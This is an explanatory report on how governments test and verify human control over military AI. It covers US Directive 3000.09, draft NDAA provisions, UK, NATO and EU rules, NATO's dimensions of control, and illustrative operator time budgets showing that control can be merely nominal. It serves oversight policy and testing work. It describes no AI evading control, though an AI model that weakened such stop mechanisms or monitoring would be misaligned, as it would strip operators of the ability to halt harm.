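# Testing and Verifying Human Control over Military and Security AI Systems

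## Human control of military AI and what testing can show

Human control over a military AI system is the ability of responsible people to understand, direct, limit and stop what the system does in time to affect the outcome. Many governments have promised to keep that ability as they give software more military and security work, and testing is the main way to find out whether they have. Engineers and trial officers run the tests, lawyers and senior officials read the results, and someone then decides whether to release the system for operational use. These tests differ from ordinary weapons tests because they also assess the person controlling the system.

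### Three kinds of system

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, fits this definition. The Dutch human-factors researcher Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that the crew switches such a gun on and sets limits for what counts as a threat, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches, including friendly objects. The Phalanx's designers worked in the 1970s and used no AI. The usual definition therefore covers equipment that has existed for decades, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also notes. Autonomy and AI are separate properties,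 and a weapon can have either without the other.

A decision-support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of a project that the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in images from surveillance aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command now uses it. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered it to become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget. Maven can propose targets, which people then review. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could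 in theory let commands do their targeting directly from the platform, and called that "a big deal". This matters to testers because the human role could shrink considerably with little change to the software.

Prediction systems flag people or events that seem to deserve attention. A border agency, for example, might use software that gives each arriving traveller a risk score, so that officers can question those with the highest scores. Such software can cause harm without a weapon being fired, such as a wrongful detention, months of surveillance, or an attack that nobody stopped because the attacker's score was low. The US policy on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the border software, or Maven when treated as decision support.

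### Where a person sits and what that person can do

People often sort these systems by a person's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do about it and acting. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, as when an officer reviews each target that Maven proposes. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as a Phalanx crew can. A person is out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. Schraagen gives the Harpy as a rare operational example. This munition circles over an area until it detects a radar matching its criteria, then dives into the radar, destroying both.

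Department of Defense policy classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target, rather than by these labels. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific group of targets, such as a particular tank formation, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even when an operator can override it. A weapon can therefore be both "autonomous" and "on the loop", so the policy's use of "autonomous" does not mean that nobody is watching. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

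The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in the process, and they can apply even when that person has little control. Suppose a staff officer must approve or reject eighty proposed targets in an hour, and properly checking one against the original imagery takes three minutes. The officer can check only twenty. The officer is still in the loop for the other sixty, because nothing happens without approval, but has no meaningful control over them except by rejecting them all. A supervisor on the loop also lacks control if noticing a mistake takes six seconds and the gun fires after four. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any system that works faster than its operator can check. Even when they have time, people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

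Time, authority and good information together do not guarantee a sound decision. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but their fire went to the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos uses the episode to argue for keeping people in lethal decisions in close ground combat, because he believes machines compute but do not judge. He allows that software that flagged contradictions between the reports he received might have helped. The account is one officer's memory and involved no AI, but one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that full authority over a decision guarantees control over its consequences.

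Schraagen holds that people exercise much of their control long before anyone fires, when they choose targets, set limits and plan the mission, which may involve hundreds of people over months. On this view, a cruise missile that no operator steers may be under better control than a weapon whose operator has to decide in seconds, under stress. The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does little to show that control is unnecessary afterwards. She seems right when the scene can change. Careful planning deals with the risks that planners could foresee, but it cannot respond to a bus that pulls up beside the target ten minutes after launch.

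### The vocabulary of testing

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. The Department of Defense requires both verification and validation of its autonomous weapons, though its glossary defines neither. Between states, verification also means checking that a government is keeping a commitment.

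Suppose the specification for an armed drone requires it to break off an attack within two seconds of a stop command. Engineers can verify the drone by sending the command five hundred times and timing the response. To validate it, they would have to put an operator in a control van at three in the morning, with a poor video link and four drones to watch, and see whether the operator recognises when to send the command. The drone can pass the first test and fail the second even if its code has no errors.

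An assurance case brings such results together in a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. For the drone, the claim might be that the operator can stop any attack before the weapon leaves the rail. The timing data and the night trial are evidence. The argument must include reasons why a trial in a van, with that crew and that video link, is a fair guide to what will happen in a war. This argument is often the weakest part of the case, and writing it down lets reviewers challenge it.

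Testers judge a system against rules that differ in how clearly they define failure. A principle states an aim. One of the department's principles for AI is that it should be "governable", which includes the ability to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A programme cannot fail a principle as such, because a principle comes with no test. A policy requirement obliges someone to do or show something. For instance, before a weapon is fielded, senior US officials must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. A programme can fail this requirement, but only in the officials' opinion, because the policy does not fix how much judgment is appropriate. A technical standard with a pass mark removes most of the need for opinion. The drone's two-second limit is such a standard, and a drone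 that takes three seconds fails regardless of who tests it. Guidance is advice on how to do the work, and a tester may depart from it for a good reason.

A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that bear on military AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is called an international standard, but it is a voluntary scheme for how an organisation should manage its AI. An organisation could follow it faithfully and still own a drone that takes a minute to stop.

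### Why a test of the software cannot settle the matter

Testing targeting software alone cannot establish human control, because control also depends on the people using the software and the conditions they work in. For example, two units might use identical copies of the same software. In one, trained analysts have ten minutes for each proposed target and can open the original imagery. In the other, a tired crew has thirty seconds and sees only the software's summary. The analysts have real control over what happens and the crew has very little, yet any test of the software alone must give the same result for both units.

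Software tests are still useful because they can show that human control is absent. If the stop command fails, even the best crew cannot stop the attack. A system therefore has to pass these tests, but passing them never proves that people can control it.

US policy partly recognises this. The Department of Defense counts human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, takes a narrower view, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The definition does not specify who monitors the system or how much time that person has. For testing, the memorandum lists confidentiality,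 integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability as the qualities to assure. A laboratory could measure most of these without an operator present.

Callahan wants testers to ask whether they can prove that a specific system, in a specific context, does its task lawfully, instead of asking whether an AI can be trustworthy. This is an improvement because the new question can be answered. (Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds such tests, so he has an interest in the conclusion.) But his question leaves out the people who use the system. In his main example, software watches a convoy of pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive, and testers try it on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes. The results would show how well the software tells the trucks apart, but not whether the commander who receives its answer can recognise a wrong one. Callahan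 does propose giving operators the findings of adversarial tests as a guide to the software's weak points. This ought to help, but only a trial with operators could show how much.

The situation is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Schraagen compares military AI with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona and which then struggled with broken traffic lights and crossing cyclists. He also imagines a coalition commander deciding whether to use a system built by another country. The commander asks whether anyone has tested it thoroughly, and the experts say yes. Their answer may be honest but of little use, because it covers the test conditions and the commander needs to know how the system will perform in tomorrow's conditions. No trial can cover every condition. Schraagen suggests increasing the number and variety of scenarios with the risk, which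 is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much testing is enough.

### Where the demand came from

The demand entered US policy in November 2012, when the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons and says that people misread it, with campaigners suspecting a secret stockpile of killer robots and many inside the department believing that it banned such weapons. The 2023 revision kept the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had missed a chance to clarify it.

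Meanwhile, diplomats and campaigners at the United Nations talks on conventional weapons argued over a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Many states have endorsed it without agreeing on what it means. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, but it also makes the phrase hard to use in testing, because testers need to know what would count as a failure.

Since then the emphasis has moved from principles towards evidence. The department adopted its principles for AI in 2020, and its 2023 policy made named officials responsible for turning them into "concrete, testable requirements". In June 2026 the White House gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to express concern about a rapid update.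 He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

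## Which rules require human control to be tested

American testers of autonomous weapons must most directly satisfy Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense. It binds the armed services and the department's other branches, but it binds manufacturers only through their contracts. The defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a law Congress passed in December 2023 requires the secretary to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days. In 2026 a Senate committee tried to turn much of the directive's content into law. Britain and NATO have their own texts, which are less specific about weapons. The European Union's AI Act sets more concrete human oversight duties than most of these texts, but it exempts military systems.

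### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is hard to measure, but the provisions around it are easier to test. The Department of Defense requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, during development and under operational conditions. The results must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have controls that are easy to understand, a view of the system's state, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

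The rule about limits is the easiest of these to test because each mission has its own numerical limits. If a commander authorises a munition to search a square five kilometres across for twenty minutes, testers can fly it, jam its navigation, and check whether it leaves the square or keeps searching after twenty minutes. The rule about controls is harder to test because only a trial with operators can show whether they understand a display, and the directive does not specify what share of them must understand it or how quickly.

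The word "appropriate" also applies to the weapon itself. In a summary of the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense says a weapon must have demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability" under realistic conditions. This is less of a problem than the phrase about judgment, because engineers routinely write a reliability figure into each weapon's requirements but have no comparable practice for human judgment.

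Autonomous weapons also go through a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, which examines the design and the plan for testing it. The under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, which examines the test results. A legal review accompanies each decision. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review's requirements, but not the legal review.

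The early review may matter more to testers, because the officials can object to a weak test plan while it is still easy to change. For example, they can see before the weapon is built that a plan with no operators in it would produce no evidence about human judgment.

### Which systems escape the review

Several groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they would act as autonomous ones;
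- weapons under an operator's supervision that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attack, and that engage objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

The Phalanx, one of the oldest autonomous weapons in American service, is of a type that needs no senior approval when it is used on a crewed warship, because it then fits the description of supervised local defence. A munition like the Harpy, which searches for radars to attack far from anything it might be protecting, would need senior approval.

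Weapons that don't need the review must still be tested, and their designs must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but no senior official has to sign a statement that the designs do so. For example, a drone that attacks only the vehicle its operator has picked is semi-autonomous and needs no review. If the manufacturer adds a software setting that lets the drone pick its own vehicle, the drone now has an autonomous mode and needs the review, even if every unit leaves the setting off. The disagreement over definitions that Tan describes is therefore partly about which weapons senior officials will review.

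The directive entirely excludes other systems, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. In the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense added systems that are not weapons to its 2012 list of exclusions. This addition keeps Maven outside the directive when it counts as decision support.

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, and the deadline for it passed in September at the latest. The order itself did not change any requirements, but anyone planning a trial from the 2023 text should first check that it has not been replaced.

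### The Senate committee's text

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts it among the few bills that must pass. The act for fiscal 2026 is law and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many of them speed up adoption. Others require the defence department to write standards and frameworks, and to set up a steering committee of senior officials who will make policy on matters including evaluation. These duties to produce rules do not require anyone to show that people can control a particular weapon.

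The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 with its draft for fiscal 2027. It approved the draft 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The relevant sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are 1647 (policy for autonomous weapons and for buying AI), 1651 (guidance and prohibitions) and 1653 (human oversight of the use of force).

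The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of the draft's language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, while requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, unlike the directive, spells out the principle in a single list of features.

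The first two items require that operators be able to supervise the system and that the system include methods for intervening in or ending an attack. A tester can time a stop command, but supervision is vaguer, since an operator watching a screen is supervising in some sense even if the screen updates too late to be useful. Read literally, both items would also be hard for a munition like the Harpy to meet, because nobody can intervene after it is launched.

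The system must also have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. To test this, engineers could crash the targeting software during an engagement and measure how long the crew takes to regain working controls. But manual control is not always the safe state, because nobody can take over a drone whose radio link has failed, and a crew aiming by hand has little chance against a fast missile. The directive's rule that the weapon must break off the engagement or seek new input suits the drone better.

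Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, but "adequate" sets no minimum amount. Operators can also fail to notice a correct warning on a display, so testers would have to compare what the system was doing with what its operators believed it was doing.

The requirement to keep records of "target selection data and logic" helps investigators more than operators, who cannot read a log during an attack. It would also help testers, who could replay a decision and see what data the software had. If the program uses hand-written rules, the log can record which rule it applied. If it uses a neural network (software that learns its own criteria from examples), the log can record the image, the model version, the score and the threshold for a match. An engineer can reproduce the decision from these records, but they do not explain why the network gave that score. The committee's use of "logic"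 could require such an explanation or only the records needed to reproduce the decision, and manufacturers would presumably prefer the reading that costs less to meet.

Systems would have to comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, applicable treaties, rules of engagement and department policy. Testers can supply evidence about compliance, such as how often software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, but lawyers have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable for a given use.

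The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office evaluates weapons under realistic conditions, responsible for ensuring that systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", a standard already in the directive. To meet it, testers need a team that plays the enemy, sees which decoys fool the software and builds better ones. A range with fixed targets is not enough. Testers also need staff and money, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If both the draft and the cut were adopted, the office would have to do more testing with far less money.

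According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive treats appropriate human judgment as an aim for designers, whereas the draft would make it a legal condition for using lethal force, still without defining it.

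The draft's nuclear prohibition covers any AI "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Inspectors would test this by tracing the connections between the software and the launch system, rather than by running trials, to check that no route to a launch bypasses a person. This inspection would miss the software's influence on that person's decision. If software filters the warnings that reach a president and labels one of them a confirmed attack, a person still makes the decision, but the software has done much to shape it. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration made a broader commitment to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for those that carry it out.

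### Where the bill stands

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026, but a motion to take it up on 14 July received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the House had passed its own version, but Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still had only the Senate committee's text to compare it with. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the House version requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. That leaves the department to decide what the new policy contains, so the House and Senate texts differed considerably.

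The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on 8 December. It has a section for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between House and Senate negotiators. Its testing provisions include deputy directors for operational test and evaluation, a repository of test data with regional test hubs, and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes. Another section sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Negotiators can keep, soften or drop any provision on the committee's June list when they write such a text. The text binds nobody until both chambers have passed the same wording and it has become law, so a programme office should take its requirements from the enacted act, not from the June draft.

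### A stricter proposal

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a different approach in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), eight days before the committee finished its draft. Her bill covers much more than weapons. It labels some uses of AI "high-consequence", including software that recommends targets for lethal operations, so its rules would apply to Maven's targeting work. Before such software entered operational use, an official of at least under-secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to determine in writing that the department had tested it realistically, completed a legal and policy review, documented known failure modes, and established procedures for overriding the system. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, including a summary of the tests.

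Gillibrand also requires an accountable decision-maker with the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or shut down the system. An organisation chart can establish that an officer has the authority, but testers can show practical ability only by putting that officer under a realistic workload and checking whether they can stop the system in time.

Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons except for a short list of uses, which closely resembles the directive's list of exemptions from senior review. The directive exempts supervised defence of a crewed ship, for example, because the department regards it as routine. The bill would allow that use too, but only if the defence secretary certified the system. For uses not on the list, such as a munition that seeks out radars, the secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the system and its mission. The approval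 would lapse after three years. The bill would also bar AI from selecting nuclear targets, a restriction the Senate committee did not include.

The bill's strictest provision is partly unworkable as drafted. It allows an excepted system to be "developed, procured, fielded, or employed" only if the secretary certifies that the system has completed its developmental and operational testing. Read literally, this forbids developing a weapon until someone has tested it. The directive avoids this problem by requiring a review of the test plan before development and of the results before fielding. The bill's certification requirement would also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the bill defines to include ordinary homing missiles. Lawmakers could fix both problems with a few words.

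### Britain, NATO and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence published the mandatory part of its policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. It binds the ministry and the armed forces. JSP 936 has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defence, from logistics tools to targeting aids. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical risk, refer the most serious cases upwards, and must produce evidence throughout a system's life, including verification and validation. The policy builds on principles from 2022, one of which requires clearly defined means of human control.

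For weapons, British ministers use the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which has the same weakness as the American phrase. A project team can fail to comply with JSP 936 by skipping an assessment or leaving a post empty. It would be much harder to show that a team that did all the paperwork still provided too little human involvement, because the policy gives no figure to compare the result with.

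NATO's commitments are looser. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, two of which concern testing. The "reliability" principle requires each application to have well-defined uses, and allies to test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. The "governability" principle requires appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The allies kept the principles when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. These are political commitments, and each government applies them through its own procedures. An ally that tested nothing would face political embarrassment, but no NATO body could withdraw its weapon from service.

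The EU's AI Act of 2024, which carries penalties, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. A test plan for targeting software could use that list almost unchanged. But the Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company makes them. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force.

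Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some products that are also sold to armies. Target-recognition software that a company builds only for an army is exempt. If the same company sells its image-recognition software to both armies and border police, the civilian sale has to meet the Act's requirements, so the army may also get a product that has met them. The border agency's risk scores described earlier would probably count as high-risk, unless the agency used them only for national security, which has its own rules.

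### The dispute over "appropriate"

*A human touch* (Saxon, 2016) is a book chapter on the drafting and interpretation of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2023, Human Rights Watch criticised the missing clarification, as did the Arms Control Association, and also objected that the directive lets the department keep developing autonomous weapons as long as it follows existing law and its own procedures. It acknowledged that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with the laws of war. In an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN talks and says that changing it would have been very significant.

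In a 2018 paper, the American delegation to those talks argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. Simple arithmetic supports this. A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. A rule that gave operators 30 seconds to consider each target would prevent a warship from using its defensive guns against that missile. For a planned strike on a building, where staff may have days to consider the target, the same 30 seconds would be far too lenient.

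Critics tend to overlook the delegation's second point, which is that an operator may have complete control of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if they only press a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. This operator would get a perfect score on a measure of control, such as whether the button exists and works.

Both points are sound, but the department has concluded too much from them. They show that no single number can serve for all weapons, not that a particular weapon can do without one. The directive sets no universal reliability figure either, so programmes write their own before testing starts. They could do the same for human judgment, and the timing would matter a great deal. Suppose operators in a trial catch seven of every ten bad recommendations. If officials decide afterwards that seven is appropriate, the system could hardly have failed.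 If they set the figure at nine beforehand, the system has failed, and they must fix it or explain in public or to Congress why they are fielding it anyway.

The best objection to setting a required level in advance is that designers aim at whatever gets measured. Given a target for time per decision, a manufacturer may provide the time without considering whether operators use it to think. That is a real risk, but it counts more against crude measures than against setting a level in advance. The present arrangement does provide a check, since three senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon, but an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the review was demanding or lenient.

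The proposals in Congress narrow the gap but don't close it. A weapon with no means of stopping an attack would clearly lack a feature required by the Senate committee's list, but a weapon whose stop button nobody has time to press might still satisfy it. Gillibrand's bill comes closer by requiring any request to Congress for an otherwise forbidden weapon to describe the level of human judgment to be exercised over it. The department would then have to commit in writing, before fielding the weapon, to what "appropriate" means for it. But the bill keeps the old phrase, undefined, for the systems on its list of exceptions.

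| Text | Whom it binds | What they must show | Pass mark for human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | US Department of Defense | The weapon works under realistic conditions, keeps to its commander's limits and allows appropriate levels of human judgment | None; senior officials decide for the weapons they review |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | Nobody unless it becomes law, then the department | Supervision, means of stopping an attack, fail-safe manual control, monitoring data, targeting records, realistic testing; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No figure, but a missing feature is a failure |
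| Gillibrand's bill | Nobody unless it becomes law, then the department | Completed testing, a decision-maker with practical ability to stop the system, and an exception or approval by Congress for each autonomous weapon | No figure; some requests must describe the level of judgment |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Risk assessment, named responsibility, verification and validation through the system's life | None |
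| NATO principles | Allied governments, politically | Testing within defined uses, appropriate human-machine interaction, ability to switch off | None |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI, except for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | People can understand, disregard and stop the system | None in the Act itself |

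## Turning human control into requirements that can be passed or failed

To decide before its trials begin how much human control is enough, a programme has to split the idea into measurable parts. NATO researchers have done much of this work. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes the results. The paper gives their own views, not those of the Ministry of Defence.

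A NATO exploratory team named six dimensions of human control over an AI system. The person must be free to choose between courses of action, able to change what the system does, and have time to do so. They must also understand the situation, understand the state of the system, and be able to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. A later NATO task group, HFM-330, condensed them into a working description under which people have control if they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to bring about an effect or prevent one.

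The task group then drafted example requirements in the form that engineers use in contracts. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. The square brackets mark where each project must insert its own figure and acceptance test. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as unambiguous and either testable or measurable, and the examples do not meet that definition until a project fills in the brackets. "Sufficient" is no more measurable than "appropriate", but a project team can find out how many seconds are sufficient for one weapon on one kind of mission.

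### Filling in the brackets

For example, the operator of the armed drone described earlier, who watches four drones from a van, needs to know what is happening around each target and what each drone is doing. An operator may see that a bus has stopped beside the target but not realise that the drone has already begun its attack, so the requirement needs a separate figure for each kind of knowledge. Testers can measure both by pausing a simulation at random and questioning the operator. They can also test how well the operator predicts a drone's behaviour by asking what it will do if its link fails and then cutting the link.

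Having a stop button is different from having the authority to press it. The NATO examples concern what the equipment provides, so a system could satisfy them even if standing orders required the operator to phone a senior officer before aborting an attack. In that case, the time calculation should include the call. The range of choices also matters. Software that only lets the operator accept or reject one recommended attack gives less freedom than software that also lets the operator wait or send the drone home.

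A requirement should also state how many systems one person supervises, because an operator who controls one drone well may lose track of four. Boardman and McNeish note that this number may exceed human capacity, but it is not one of the six dimensions. For decision-support software, the equivalent figure is the number of proposals per hour. The staff officer described earlier could properly check only twenty targets an hour, so the software would need to hold back any beyond that.

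The limits people set before a mission are the easiest part to write down. The NATO examples call for the ability to constrain a system by time, area and permitted behaviour. The table below fills in all of these parts for the drone, with invented figures.

| Part of control | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the situation | At random pauses, operators correctly report what is within 100 metres of the target in 90 cases out of 100 |
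| Knowledge of the system | At the same pauses, they correctly report which drones are attacking in 98 cases out of 100 |
| Prediction | They correctly predict what a drone will do after losing its link in 95 cases out of 100 |
| Authority | The operator may abort any attack without asking permission |
| Means of intervention | Commands to abort, wait and return home work at every stage until the weapon leaves the drone |
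| Time | When an attack ought to stop, the operator stops it within 30 seconds in 95 cases out of 100 |
| Number of systems | Every figure above holds while one operator supervises four drones |
| Limits set beforehand | The drone attacks only listed types of vehicle, inside the mission area, for at most 20 minutes |

A drone can fail any row of this table, and its manufacturer can tell in advance what would count as failing. People could dispute the figures, but they would be disputing something specific, such as whether operators should be allowed to misread their screens 2% of the time.

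### A time budget

Testing whether a person can intervene in time partly means adding up how long each step takes. To use illustrative figures again, suppose a drone raises an alert because something near its target has changed, and the harm becomes irreversible 30 seconds later.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the alert | 8 | 8 |
| The operator understands what has changed | 10 | 18 |
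| The operator decides to abort | 4 | 22 |
| The link carries the command | 2 | 24 |
| The drone breaks off | 3 | 27 |

The attack stops with three seconds to spare. Now suppose that another drone raises an alert at the same moment. The first alert occupies the operator for 22 seconds, after which the link and the drone complete the stop without the operator. The operator then turns to the second alert, which takes another 27 seconds, so the second attack would stop at 49 seconds, 19 seconds too late. Even if the operator heard both alarms at once and needed no extra time to notice the second, that attack would stop at 41 seconds, which is still too late.

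This drone therefore fails the row on the number of systems, although it would pass any test that used one drone at a time. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can keep control of each system in a network but lose control of the network as a whole, which happens here with only two drones. They also describe a concern at the UN talks on autonomous weapons about "nominal" control, where a person is included mainly to satisfy policy, can do little, and may take the blame afterwards. The operator in this example has real control over the first attack but only nominal control over the second.

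Under this budget, two simultaneous alerts fit into 30 seconds only if the operator spends no more than 12.5 seconds on each, because the link and the drone need the last five seconds. A better display might achieve that, but it would have to cut the operator's time per alert by almost half. A second operator would fix the fault, as would a rule that only one drone may attack at a time. Alternatively, the drone could break off automatically if nobody has confirmed the attack by second 27. That default would not suit a warship's gun, because an incoming missile would keep coming after the gun stopped firing.

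All of these times are averages, which a requirement should avoid. Suppose that ten operators take 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 36 and 38 seconds to stop an attack. Their average is 27 seconds, so the group meets a requirement for an average of 30 seconds or less, yet two of the ten attacks go ahead. The requirement should instead set the share of attacks that operators must stop in time, as the table does with 95 in 100, and specify that the trial include the tired crews and weak links expected in service.

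Testers should time the whole sequence rather than add up separate figures for each step. Adding the slowest time for every step overstates the total if the person who is slowest to notice is quick to decide, while adding typical times understates it if fatigue slows every step at once. The trial should also include attacks that ought to go ahead, because otherwise an operator who aborts everything by reflex would get an excellent score.

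### What the NATO report and the AutoPractices toolkit add

HFM-330 published its full findings as NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), which the alliance released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report classifies control by when it is exercised (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. Who exercises control affects who should take part in a trial. If a planner draws the search area, a commander approves it and an operator watches the video, a trial that involves only the operator leaves out two of the people on whom control depends.

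The report also presents 17 methods for securing human control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations. Nordic Defence Sector adds that the group sees no universal solution and treats human control as belonging to a complex arrangement of people and technology, not as a simple attribute. This fits the case for testing operators and software together. The risk is that claims of human control become easier to make and harder to disprove as control is spread more widely across an organisation. A project that adopts ten of the 17 methods has probably improved its chances of securing human control, but it still needs a trial with a pass mark to find out whether its operators can stop the drone.

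The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, made with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Forty-nine people from technical, military, legal and political fields contributed through a survey, interviews and workshops. The toolkit uses the term "human agency" instead of "control", and defines it as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects the system's use. This definition largely overlaps with NATO's dimensions, but the toolkit applies it to everyone who works on a system, not only the operator.

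The toolkit's main addition is a timetable. It divides a system's life into nine stages and assigns most of the decisions needed to fill in NATO's brackets to the first stage, before development begins. Political and strategic decision-makers should then set limits on area, time and types of target. They should also decide which risks they will accept and how long a system may run before someone must retest it. Greater risk should mean more human intervention. The toolkit also suggests limiting the overall speed of decision-making, which would support a cap on the number of targets that software may propose in an hour.

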